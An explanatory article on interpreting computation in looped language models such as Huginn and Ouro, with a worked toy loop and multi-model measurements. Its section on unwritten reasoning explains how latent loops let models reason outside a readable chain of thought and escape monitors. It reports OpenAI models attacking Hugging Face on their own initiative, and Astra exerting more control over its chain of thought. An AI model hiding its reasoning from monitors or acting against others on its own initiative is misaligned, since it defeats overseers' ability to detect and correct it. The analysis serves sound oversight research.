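# Interpreting Computation in Looped and Recurrent-Depth Networks

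## What looped networks are and why their working can be hidden

A looped network, or recurrent-depth network, is a neural network that applies one block of layers several times, with the same weights each time, before producing an output. An ordinary deep network sends its input through each layer once. Looping adds computation without adding parameters. For example, a model that stores 24 layers and runs them four times does as much sequential work as a 96-layer model. Several research groups have released looped language models since 2025, most with one to four billion parameters.

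Between passes, the network's partial results exist only as long lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's outputs by the computation inside it, so they have to find the partial results in those numbers and work out which parts of the network produced them.

### From text to scores

Looped language models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. The vector at any point in the network is called the token's hidden state.

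Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps. First, a set of attention heads brings in information from earlier tokens. Each head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it, so researchers treat the vector as a running sum and call it the residual stream.

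The output head, at the top of the network, multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process starts again with that token appended to the text.

### The loop itself

Write h(t) for the hidden states of all the tokens after t iterations, and F for the repeated block, which may contain four layers or forty-eight. The simplest looped network computes

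h(t+1) = F(h(t))

with the embedded prompt as h(0). The prompt enters once and afterwards exists only inside the hidden state. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call this a carry loop. The alternative is a re-read loop, in which the block receives an encoded copy of the prompt, e, at every iteration:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

Researchers call the repeated supply of e "input injection". It made models much more resistant to noise in tests by Olszowiec and colleagues. When they added noise four times as large as the state at the entrance to the loop, every carry model they tested produced broken or unrelated text, because a carry loop has no source for the question other than its state. Noise fifty times as large as the state left the re-read models mostly unharmed.

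Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced Huginn, the best-known re-read model, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters and three parts. A prelude of two layers turns the prompt into e. The state starts as random noise. At each iteration, a learned matrix merges the current state with e, and a core of four layers processes the result. After the last iteration, a coda of two layers, followed by the output head, turns the state into probabilities. Huginn has eight distinct layers, but running 32 iterations takes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer executions.

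During training, Geiping and colleagues used a random number of iterations for each sequence, with a mean of 32 and occasional much larger values. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight iterations. They took the random starting state and the repeated input from earlier work on small networks, where both had helped the loop settle into the same state wherever it began.

Most of Huginn's skill at multi-step problems depends on the loop. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the model got none right with one iteration and between 35% and 42% right with 32, depending on how strictly the graders matched answers. On hard tasks, its single-iteration scores hardly changed between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, while its 32-iteration scores kept rising. An analysis that examined each layer only once would therefore miss almost all of the computation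 behind Huginn's arithmetic.

The designs below recur throughout the literature. The specifications are those that Olszowiec and colleagues list, apart from Ouro's training on every iteration.

| Model | Loop | Layers before, in and after the loop | Iterations in training | Starting state | Trained halting gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (3.5B) | re-read | 2, 4, 2 | random, mean 32 | random noise | no |
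| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 0, 24, 0 | always 4, with deep supervision | embedded prompt | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 0, 48, 0 | always 4, with deep supervision | embedded prompt | yes |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | re-read | 4, 6, 4 | random, mean 16 | random noise | no |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8, 8, 8 | random, mean 8 | random noise | no |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 2, 25, 1 | up to 20, as the gate allows | embedded prompt | yes |

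Ouro's developers used deep supervision, which means they trained the output head on the state after every iteration, not only the last. Each iteration therefore has to end in a state from which the head can make a prediction. They also trained "Thinking" versions of Ouro further on reasoning. "Retrofitted" models are ordinary trained networks that were converted into looped ones. McLeish and colleagues cut several such networks, including OLMo-2 and Llama, into a prelude, a core and a coda, and trained each further as a loop. LoopUS is a similar conversion of Qwen3-1.7B, but it carries its prompt instead of re-reading it.

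The idea predates these models. Recurrent networks, in use since the 1980s, also reuse one set of weights, but at successive steps along a sequence rather than repeatedly at the same position. In 2016 Graves introduced a way for recurrent networks to learn how many steps to take, and in 2018 Dehghani and colleagues brought repeated layers to the transformer with the Universal Transformer. A year later Bai and colleagues introduced deep equilibrium models, which skip the iteration and solve directly for a state that the block would leave unchanged. Huginn's input injection and random training depth come from small "deep thinking" networks published in 2021 and 2022. Geiping and colleagues scaled the approach to billions of parameters in 2025, and Zhu and colleagues released Ouro later that year.

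### When the loop stops

Any loop needs a halting rule to determine when it stops. The simplest rule is to run a fixed number of iterations. Ouro and LoopUS have a halting gate, a small trained component that uses the current hidden state to determine whether to stop. Huginn has no such gate, but Geiping and colleagues could still stop it early by comparing its output probabilities between successive iterations and ending the loop once they barely changed. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes another variant, mixture-of-recursions, in which a learned router assigns each token one, two or more passes.

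A trained gate does its own computation on the same state that holds the answer, so it may fire at a different iteration from the one at which the answer formed. Anyone studying the answer has to distinguish the two iterations.

### What a circuit is when the weights repeat

In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of connected components, usually attention heads and MLPs, that researchers have shown by intervention to carry out a given computation. To intervene, they change a component's output while the network runs and check that the result changes as their explanation predicts. Observing that a head becomes active whenever the model adds two numbers is not enough, because its activity might be a by-product of the addition.

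In an ordinary transformer, "the fifth head of layer 12" refers to one computation per token. In Ouro-2.6B, it refers to four, because the layer runs four times. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call each execution of a layer during a forward pass a "virtual layer". Ouro-2.6B stores 48 layers and has 192 virtual layers, and a circuit in it consists of components at specific virtual layers.

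The distinction matters whenever the state differs, even though the weights are identical. A head's weights fix how it responds to its input, but that input changes with each iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues gave several models passages that stated the answer to a question, and measured how much the last token of the prompt attended to the answer. At the first iteration, the answer got no more attention in any model than it would have if attention were spread evenly over the text. By the third iteration, its attention in Ouro-1.4B had risen sixteenfold, to about twice the even share. The measurement came from the same layer every time, so whether "this layer finds the answer" is true depends on the iteration.

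In other looped models, the state stops changing as the loop runs. Blayney and colleagues proved that when this happens, each layer's attention pattern must stop changing too. Late iterations are then close to copies of each other, so a researcher can know nearly everything about what a component does there without knowing which iteration it is in. But Ouro's state keeps drifting, so researchers need to measure whether each model's state settles.

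Shared weights also complicate experiments. Deleting a head's weights removes the head from every iteration, so if the answer then fails, the experimenter learns only that the head matters in at least one of them. To find out which, the experimenter has to change the head's output in a single iteration and leave the others alone. Looping also creates connections that don't exist in a network whose layers run once, because a head can read at iteration 3 what it wrote at iteration 2. In a re-read loop, e also feeds into every iteration, so information found at iteration 5 may have been carried over from iteration 1 or may have just arrived from the prompt.

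### How a result can be present but missing from the logits

The obvious way to follow a loop is to apply the output head after each iteration and see which token scores highest. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that this works better in looped models than in ordinary ones, because every iteration ends at the same point in the network as the final one. But the hidden state may still contain a result that isn't visible in the logits, which can happen in three ways.

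The result may lie in directions of the hidden state that do not affect the output probabilities. Ignoring a rescaling step, the logits are Wh, where W is the output head's matrix and h is the hidden state. If h = a + b and Wb = 0, then Wh = Wa, so b can hold any information without changing the logits. Even if Wb is not zero, the softmax probabilities stay the same when b raises every logit by the same amount.

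The result may also be coded differently at that depth. The output head reads information in the form the final layers produce, and the same information can exist earlier in another form, as a number can be in binary before a program prints it in decimal. In Huginn, two coda layers stand between the loop and the output head, so applying the head directly to a state from the loop skips the translation they perform. The fact that every iteration ends in the same place doesn't help with states in the middle of the block, such as those after the tenth of Ouro's 24 layers, and it doesn't guarantee anything about iterations beyond those used in training.

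The last possibility is that the result affects the output only later. Logits are scores for the next token, and much of what a model computes isn't used to choose that token. Asked "Is 17 × 3 more than 50? Answer yes or no," a model might well compute 51 on the way, but 51 is never a candidate for the next word, and its only visible effect is to favour "yes" an iteration or two later. Carry loops always hold information for later use, because the prompt survives only in the hidden state. That state has to preserve whatever later iterations will need from the prompt, and most of this has no bearing on the next token. Attention can also delay the effect across positions, because what the network computes at one token can stay there until a later token's heads read it.

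These can combine, and they look alike from the outside because the output head shows nothing in each case. A blank reading is therefore weak evidence that no computation has taken place.

### Why unwritten reasoning matters

Most current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps, usually with the help of a second model, to catch unintended behaviour. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

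The case for relying on such reading, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), rests on working memory. Seriously harmful actions would probably take elaborate planning, and planning requires somewhere to keep intermediate results. Within one pass through an ordinary transformer, information only moves upward through a fixed number of layers. A longer chain of reasoning has to return to the bottom layer, which it can only do as a written token. A loop adds a second route by returning the block's output to its own input as a vector, without turning it into text. Geiping and colleagues count this among the attractions of their design, which they hope will capture "types of reasoning that are not easily represented in words".

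How much this changes depends on the number of iterations. Raschka objects that reusing layers does not suppress a written chain of thought but adds computation before the next token, as making a model bigger also does. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online essay from September 2026, agrees for models of equal depth. It argues that 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, and perhaps slightly easier, since repeated weights can express less. Its greater concern is that a looped model can be made deeper after training. An ordinary model's depth is fixed by then, whereas Huginn, trained with a mean of 32 iterations, still works at 64. The essay quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who compares the iteration count to a dial that a developer could set low now and turn up later.

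Nobody has settled how much hidden depth is too much. The essay cites Fabien Roger's proposal to treat a model as reasoning mainly in text unless it can perform more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through text. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so 250 loops would stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving asked specialists in circuit complexity and reports that they agree a depth limit restricts computation only if the limit is very low, and that a limit in the hundreds is a "fake bound". If Irving is right, ordinary transformers can already do a lot of computation without writing it out, and looping enlarges an existing problem.

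### Which deployed models loop

At least one released model is definitely looped. Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose weights are public, runs the same 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Raschka, citing the model's technical report, says its developers found that further passes barely improved it and made training much slower. The evidence is weaker for a larger model, GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released on 23 November 2026. A Chinese news item, Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), connects it with a "Loop Transformer".

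The case that drew public attention is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a new technique improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to the September essay, the article said that the technique was similar to that of Geiping and colleagues and that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the written reasoning legible. Kahn stated as fact that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model.

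OpenAI's own statements are narrower. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This neither confirms nor denies a loop, since an ordinary model with more layers would fit the description equally well. The actual depth can't be calculated from this ratio because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no layer count. The figure of three to four loops in the September essay is its author's guess. Kahn paraphrases OpenAI researchers as saying that the company had limited its use of the looped architecture, which would amount to a confirmation, but Pachocki's on-record words concern only depth. Six days after the release, Raschka (2026) still wrote of "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Pachocki promised more details later,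 but OpenAI has not published the design, so the claim that Astra is looped still rests on press reporting.

There is firmer evidence that Astra does more reasoning without writing it down, whatever the cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from the model's chain of thought, and that the model can complete many more tasks with no written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. The card also reports that Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not the particular cause of that control. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives general reasons for the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, including better pretraining, which makes models more capable before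 they write anything. It does not mention looping.

A factor of two in depth could still matter. The September essay cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing out its working. At that rate, doubling the layers would increase the task length about sixfold. The essay expresses limited confidence in the estimate, which comes from experiments with several confounders, and predicts that repeated layers will help less than new ones.

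## A small looped network worked by hand

A looped network with only two numbers in its hidden state is small enough to work through by hand, yet it produces many of the effects that complicate work on real models. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) likewise tried their method for finding fixed points on a two-variable system before applying it to a trained recurrent network of 1,000 units.

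Call the two numbers u and v. Both start at 0, and the input is a single number x. Every iteration applies the same two rules:

new u = 0.5 × old u + x

new v = max(0, old u − 1.6)

The output head reads only v, and outputs yes if v is above 0.1 and no otherwise. The loop stops after the first iteration in which u moves by less than 0.1. Since x enters at every iteration, this is a re-read loop. If the loop runs long enough, u settles at 2x and v settles at 2x − 1.6, or at 0 if that is negative. The network then outputs yes only if x is greater than 0.85.

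| Iteration | u (x = 1) | Move in u | v | Answer | u (x = 0.5) | Move in u | v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0 | no | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.15 | yes | 0.9375 | 0.0625, stops | 0 | no |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 0.0625, stops | 0.275 | yes | (0.96875) | (0.03125) | (0) | (no) |

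The bracketed values are what the x = 0.5 run would produce if it continued.

### Depth and stopping

A forced exit takes the answer at a chosen iteration, whatever the halting rule would do. For x = 1, forced exits at iterations 1 to 5 give no, no, no, yes, yes. The answer changes at iteration 4, but u had been climbing since iteration 1. It passed 1.6 at iteration 3, and v reflected this one iteration later. The answers alone don't show the useful work the network did before iteration 4.

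The answer for x = 1 is therefore ready at iteration 4, but the loop runs until iteration 5 because the halting rule depends only on u. The first move in u equals x and each later move is half the previous one, so the number of iterations depends on how large x is, not on how close it is to 0.85. With x = 2, v reaches 0.4 at iteration 2, which is already a yes, but the loop runs until iteration 6. With x = 0.9, the right answer is also yes, but the loop stops at iteration 5 with v at 0.0875, so the output is no. One more iteration would have raised v to 0.14375 and corrected the answer.

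Real models can use the same rule, with the distance between two successive hidden states in place of the move in u. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that the rule came within one or two percentage points of the best learned gate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when the model averaged two to three iterations. The rule therefore works fairly well on average, but Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Looped Transformers* that a stable state does not guarantee a correct prediction for any single input. At x = 0.9, the state is stable but the prediction is wrong.

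### Where the state settles

A fixed point is a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. Setting new u equal to old u gives u = 0.5u + x, so u = 2x. The fixed point is (2, 0.4) for x = 1 and (1, 0) for x = 0.5.

We can test whether the loop returns to a fixed point after a disturbance by changing the state slightly and iterating. A change of d in u becomes 0.5d after one iteration and 0.25d after two. A change in v disappears after one iteration because neither rule uses the old v. These two factors, 0.5 and 0, are the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. The Jacobian has rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) at the fixed point (2, 0.4), and rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0) at (1, 0). Both matrices have the same eigenvalues and a spectral radius of 0.5, which is below 1, so both points attract nearby states.

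This loop also approaches its fixed point from far away. Starting from u = 10 with x = 1, it goes to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and on towards 2. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) calls this path independence, meaning that the long-run behaviour is the same wherever the loop starts. A network can be path independent without settling at a single point.

The factor of 0.5 also determines how far u still is from the fixed point after a move of a given size. With this factor, the remaining distance equals the last move. For example, at iteration 5, u has just moved by 0.0625 and is 0.0625 short of 2. If the factor were 0.9, the remaining distance would be nine times the last move, and the same halting rule could stop the loop with u almost 0.9 away from the fixed point.

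The toy's 0.5 is close to the values Blayney and colleagues measured in three retrofitted models. They write the looped update in the same form as the toy, as a matrix A times the state, plus a matrix B times the input, plus a nonlinear remainder. The spectral radius of A was 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 in those models. It was 0.24 in Huginn, but Huginn rescales its state at every layer, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it. In the toy, A alone determines whether the state settles, because the nonlinear part (the max) never feeds back into u. A transformer's remainder contains the attention heads and MLPs and does feed back, so the spectral radius of A is weaker evidence of whether its state will settle.

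The repeated input matters as much as the eigenvalues. Suppose x entered only once, as the starting value of u, and the rule became new u = 0.5 × old u. Then u would shrink to 0 for every x, and the loop would lose all information about its input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a general version: for almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points of a carry loop are isolated, so the input can at most select one from a predetermined set. If the loop re-reads the input, its fixed points can shift smoothly with the input, as 2x does. The theorem is about where a loop would eventually settle, so it doesn't limit what a carry loop can compute in four iterations.

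### What the head misses

Up to iteration 3, the head outputs zero for both inputs, so applying it to these intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens, would show no difference between the runs. But u is twice as large in one run as in the other from the first iteration onward. The head does not use u, which affects the answer only later.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, would find the difference using only a cut-off on u. If it were trained at iteration 1, where u is 1 or 0.5, it might put the cut-off halfway, at 0.75. That cut-off fails at iteration 3 because both possible values of u, 1.75 and 0.875, lie above it. The information is still there, but its scale has changed, so the probe needs retraining for each iteration.

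A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use to compute its answer. If we added a third number, w, that copied x at every iteration and affected nothing else, a probe would recover the input from w just as well as from u.

The same gap between head and probe appears in trained networks. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a chain of links from one node to the next. In the model where they compared the two, the output head never put more than 0.10 of its probability on nodes the walk had already passed, but probes could still recover those nodes for about two more iterations.

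### What a derivative shows

The derivative of v with respect to u after iteration 1 measures how much v would have changed later if that u had been slightly larger. In the x = 1 run, v at iteration 3 depends on u after iteration 2, which is 1.5. That is below 1.6, so a slight increase leaves v at 0 and the derivative is 0. The derivative is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at iteration 4 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 at iteration 5. A researcher who chose v at iteration 3 as the target would therefore conclude that the early u was irrelevant, even though it influences v at iterations 4 and 5.

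The Jacobian lens uses derivatives averaged over many inputs to carry a hidden state forward to a later layer, then applies the output head. In the x = 0.5 run, u never reaches 1.6 and every derivative of v is 0. Averaging the two runs' derivatives at iteration 5 gives 0.0625, which matches neither run's derivative.

Choosing the target is a practical problem in large models too. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the lens to Ouro, which runs four iterations. When the target was Ouro's final state, the lens returned punctuation throughout the first three iterations. When the target was the end of each iteration, it returned meaningful content from the second iteration on. The final-state target failed because each iteration re-encodes its content in a way that an average derivative cannot follow from one iteration to the next, not because of a flat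 region like the one in the toy network.

A derivative of zero also describes only the effect of small changes. Raising u from 1 to 2 after iteration 1 makes v equal 0.4 at iteration 3. This matters for attribution patching, a shortcut that uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), the shortcut has become standard in automated searches for circuits. *AtP* (2024) documents the corresponding failure in attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the derivative can be close to zero even though a full replacement would change the result.

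### Changing the state and changing the input

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another, then runs the rest of the network. In the x = 1 run, we change u after iteration 2 from 1.5 to 0.75, its value at that point in the x = 0.5 run. In a second experiment, we leave the state unpatched and change the input to 0.5 from iteration 3 onward.

| Iteration | Original: u, v | u patched after iteration 2: u, v | Input changed from iteration 3: u, v |
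|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5, 0 | 0.75, 0 | 1.5, 0 |
| 3 | 1.75, 0 | 1.375, 0 | 1.25, 0 |
| 4 | 1.875, 0.15 | 1.6875, 0 | 1.125, 0 |
| 5 | 1.9375, 0.275 | 1.84375, 0.0875 | 1.0625, 0 |
| 6 | 1.96875, 0.3375 | 1.921875, 0.24375 | 1.03125, 0 |
| Stops at | 5 (yes) | 6 (yes) | 5 (no) |

If the experimenter fixes the depth at 5, the patch lowers v from 0.275 to 0.0875 and the answer flips to no. With the halting rule active, the patched u is still moving by 0.15625 at iteration 5, so the loop continues. It stops at iteration 6, after u moves by 0.078125, with v at 0.24375 and the answer yes. The patch left u 0.75 short of its unpatched value, and this gap halved at every iteration, so one extra iteration recovered the answer. An experimenter who fixed the depth would report that u after iteration 2 controls the answer, and one who used the halting rule would report that it doesn't, unless both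 also recorded when the loop stopped.

The derivative correctly predicts the change in v at iteration 5 but not at iteration 4. At iteration 5, the derivative of v with respect to u after iteration 2 is 0.25. Multiplying this by the change in u, −0.75, gives −0.1875, which is exactly the change in v. At iteration 4 the derivative is 0.5, which predicts that v falls from 0.15 to −0.225, but v cannot go below 0.

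Changing the input keeps the answer at no, because u now approaches 1 instead of 2. This is the same computation as the reverse patch, which puts u = 1.5 into the x = 0.5 run after iteration 2, since both runs then have the same state and input. So patching the lower u into the x = 1 run flips the answer at depth 5, but patching the higher u into the x = 0.5 run doesn't flip it at any depth.

Huginn, another re-read loop, responds similarly to a change of input. Partway through the loop, Wang and Reid replaced the encoded prompt with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The final output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came at iteration 12 of 16, and the old answer faded within about two iterations.

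A patch to the state can last in a loop that doesn't re-read its input, as in the models Sesodia and colleagues trained. The researchers copied the states at the answer position from a donor run into a second run that had started at a different node, then let the remaining iterations finish. In two of three trained models, every answer matched the donor run's when they patched after iteration 2 or later. In the third, this was true only from iteration 6.

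However, re-reading the input does not guarantee that a network will recover from errors. The toy network halves every error in u, but *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) found only limited self-correction in two kinds of trained looped transformer, one of which re-reads its input. Local errors persisted and compounded over long chains of reasoning.

### What the toy leaves out

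The toy has a single position and no attention, so it cannot fetch information from elsewhere, and its rule for u is the same in every state. In a looped transformer, changing what the heads attend to can change the operation the block performs. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, froze a looped network trained to follow paths through a graph and inserted a trained linear map just before one extra iteration. One version of the map made the frozen block advance one step, with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two steps, with 98.2% accuracy. Copying only the attention patterns from a run with the map into a run without it reproduced part of the effect.

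The toy also has very few dimensions, all of them labelled. In a real model, a quantity like u may be a direction spread across thousands of unlabelled numbers. More dimensions also allow more kinds of motion. In Labovich's two-number example with one eigenvalue above 1, the state approaches the fixed point along one axis, but nearly every trajectory moves away from it along the other. A state can also spiral, taking small steps that keep changing direction. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) identifies this as a reason that a rule based on step size can stop the loop too early. In the toy, u cannot spiral because it approaches its fixed point in a straight line.

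Finally, the toy's halting rule is a fixed formula, so we can see that it depends on u and not on v. Ouro's gate computes a probability of stopping from the hidden state at each iteration, and the loop ends once the accumulated probability passes a threshold. Researchers have to find out which parts of the state such a gate uses.

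## Recording every iteration and measuring how the answer depends on depth

The tables for the toy network listed both of its numbers after every iteration. The same record is much larger for a real model such as Ouro-2.6B, which has 192 virtual layers with 2,048 numbers per token at each, or about 390,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a complete record of a thousand tokens takes up nearly 0.8 gigabytes. Saving only the state at the end of each iteration cuts this by a factor of 48 and is enough to plot the answer against depth.

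### Saving each firing separately

Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a given layer runs. An ordinary hook stores the output under the layer's name, so in a looped network each iteration's output replaces the previous one. No error appears, and only the last iteration's output remains.

Wang and Reid avoid this by unrolling the loop, giving each virtual layer its own number and hook. If iterations and layers are both numbered from zero, a virtual layer's number in Ouro-2.6B is 48 × iteration + layer, so layer 10 in the third iteration is 48 × 2 + 10 = 106. In Huginn, two prelude layers run before the loop, so core layer i at iteration k has the number 2 + 4k + i.

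They describe three more faults that corrupt results without any warning:

- Huginn's code divides its iterations into a group that tracks gradients and a group that doesn't. Passing a single iteration count puts them all in the group without gradients, and every derivative through the loop comes out as exactly zero. A researcher could easily mistake this for a finding. Passing the pair (0, r) instead of r fixes it.
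- Huginn's random starting state differs from run to run, so two runs on the same prompt are different computations unless the researcher fixes the seed.
- Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later. The recomputation triggers the hooks again, and the count of iterations goes wrong, so checkpointing has to stay off.

Before using a recording, Wang and Reid check that each layer's output differs between iterations, that the last virtual layer reproduces the model's own logits exactly, that repeated runs agree bit for bit, and that the derivatives are nonzero at every iteration. These checks take little compute. Both models come with code for an older version of the Transformers library, so loading them also took some repair work.

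An altered run and an unaltered one should use the same seed, so that any difference between them comes from the alteration. The result may still depend on the starting state that seed produces, so the measurement needs repeating with other seeds.

The record should also keep prompt tokens apart from answer tokens. Olszowiec and colleagues let each model write its answer, then passed the prompt and answer through it again and recorded every iteration. The true next token is known for a prompt token, so each iteration's prediction can be scored as right or wrong. For an answer token, the prediction is compared with the token the model actually wrote, which measures how early that token appears, whether or not it is correct. In Ouro-1.4B, the top prediction after one iteration was already the final one for about 80% of answer tokens, but only 66% of prompt tokens.

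This procedure runs the full loop for every generated token, so each intermediate prediction follows text that the model wrote at full depth. A model that stopped after one iteration would build on its own less refined tokens, and its errors could accumulate. Olszowiec and colleagues left that experiment to future work.

### What to measure at each depth

Once the states are saved, a researcher can force an exit at every iteration and compare the predictions. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) uses forced exits to evaluate the states separately from the rule for choosing among them. Several measures are useful, but each misses something.

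| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of top choices that are correct | The depth at which right answers appear or disappear | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Log-loss | Average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token | Changes in probability that leave the top choice alone | Whether a few very bad predictions cause the change |
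| Expected calibration error | Group predictions by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups | Confidence that grows without accuracy | Whether the predictions are any good; a model that is 30% confident and 30% accurate scores perfectly |
| Top-choice changes | Number of times the top token differs from the previous iteration's | Repeated revision | Whether the revisions help |
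| Decision iteration | First iteration after which the top token never changes | When the output token becomes final | Correctness, and all other changes in the state |
| Fixed and broken | Share of tokens wrong at the first iteration and right at the last, and the reverse | Opposite changes behind a flat accuracy curve | Everything between the first and last iterations |

Suppose six iterations give the top tokens 7, 9, 7, 7, 7, 7. The top choice changes twice and the decision iteration is 3, even though 7 was already on top at iteration 1. If the recording had ended after iteration 2, the decision iteration would have been 2 and the final token 9. The decision iteration therefore depends on where the recording ends. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six iterations although it was trained with four, so a token in their data counts as decided only if it stayed on top through two iterations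 beyond the number used in training.

### Eight models compared

The decision figures below are averages over four prompt sets: MATH competition problems, GSM8K, simple arithmetic, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. The other columns cover only prompt tokens and include a fifth set, questions about text passages.

| Model | Iterations run | Answer tokens decided at iteration 1 | Accuracy at first, best and last iteration | Fixed | Broken |
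|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 80% | 0.534, 0.605, 0.580 | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 76% | 0.484, 0.505, 0.463 | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 89% | 0.561, 0.604, 0.602 | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 85% | 0.476, 0.486, 0.452 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 20 | 33% | 0.240, 0.421, 0.420 | 20.1% | 2.1% |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 88% | 0.368, 0.404, 0.402 | 6.5% | 3.1% |
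| Huginn | 16 | 33% | 0.454, 0.622, 0.620 | 19.1% | 2.5% |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 16 | 88% | 0.437, 0.455, 0.453 | 4.3% | 2.8% |

In six of the eight models, the model's top choice after one iteration was the same as its final one for between 76% and 89% of answer tokens. The figure was 33% for both LoopUS and Huginn. LoopUS reached 96% after the second iteration, while Huginn needed 8 to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90%.

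Base Ouro predicted prompt tokens best at iteration 3 or 4, close to its training depth. Running Ouro-1.4B to iteration 6 lowered its accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580 and raised its calibration error from a low of 0.057 to 0.087. Huginn improved steadily and had made 95% of its gain by iteration 8 to 10. Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2 gained a few points early and then stayed flat.

The Thinking versions of Ouro are the exception, because their loops introduced more errors than they corrected. Log-loss was higher at the last iteration than at the first, by 5% in the 1.4B model and 22% in the 2.6B model. Olszowiec and colleagues describe these models as getting worse with every iteration, which slightly overstates the result, since the smaller model peaked at iteration 5 on two of the five sets of prompts.

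It would be a mistake to conclude that Ouro-Thinking's later iterations are useless. Predicting the next word of a question is not the same skill as answering it, and there is direct evidence that the later iterations help with answers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, took the logits after the first iteration, z(1), and after the last, z(R), and generated text from

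z′ = z(R) + ω(z(R) − z(1))

where ω sets how far to push in the direction the loop had already moved. If the later iterations had only done damage, pushing further the same way should have made the answers worse. Instead, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 61.88% to 73.33%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four of them, but the model also improved on the 2025 AIME and on OlympiadBench.

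Olszowiec and colleagues also found that for 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration predicted the right token but the last one did not. This is partly because several guesses are more likely to include the right token than one guess is. A majority vote across iterations never beat the best single iteration.

### Agreement with the final answer

The decision iteration is determined by comparing each prediction with the model's final one, so an early mistake that never changes counts as an early success. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, ran Huginn for 32 iterations on multiple-choice questions and compared its choice at each depth with both its final choice and the correct answer. At iteration 16, its choice matched the final one on 108 of 128 MMLU questions, but both were wrong on 68 of those 108.

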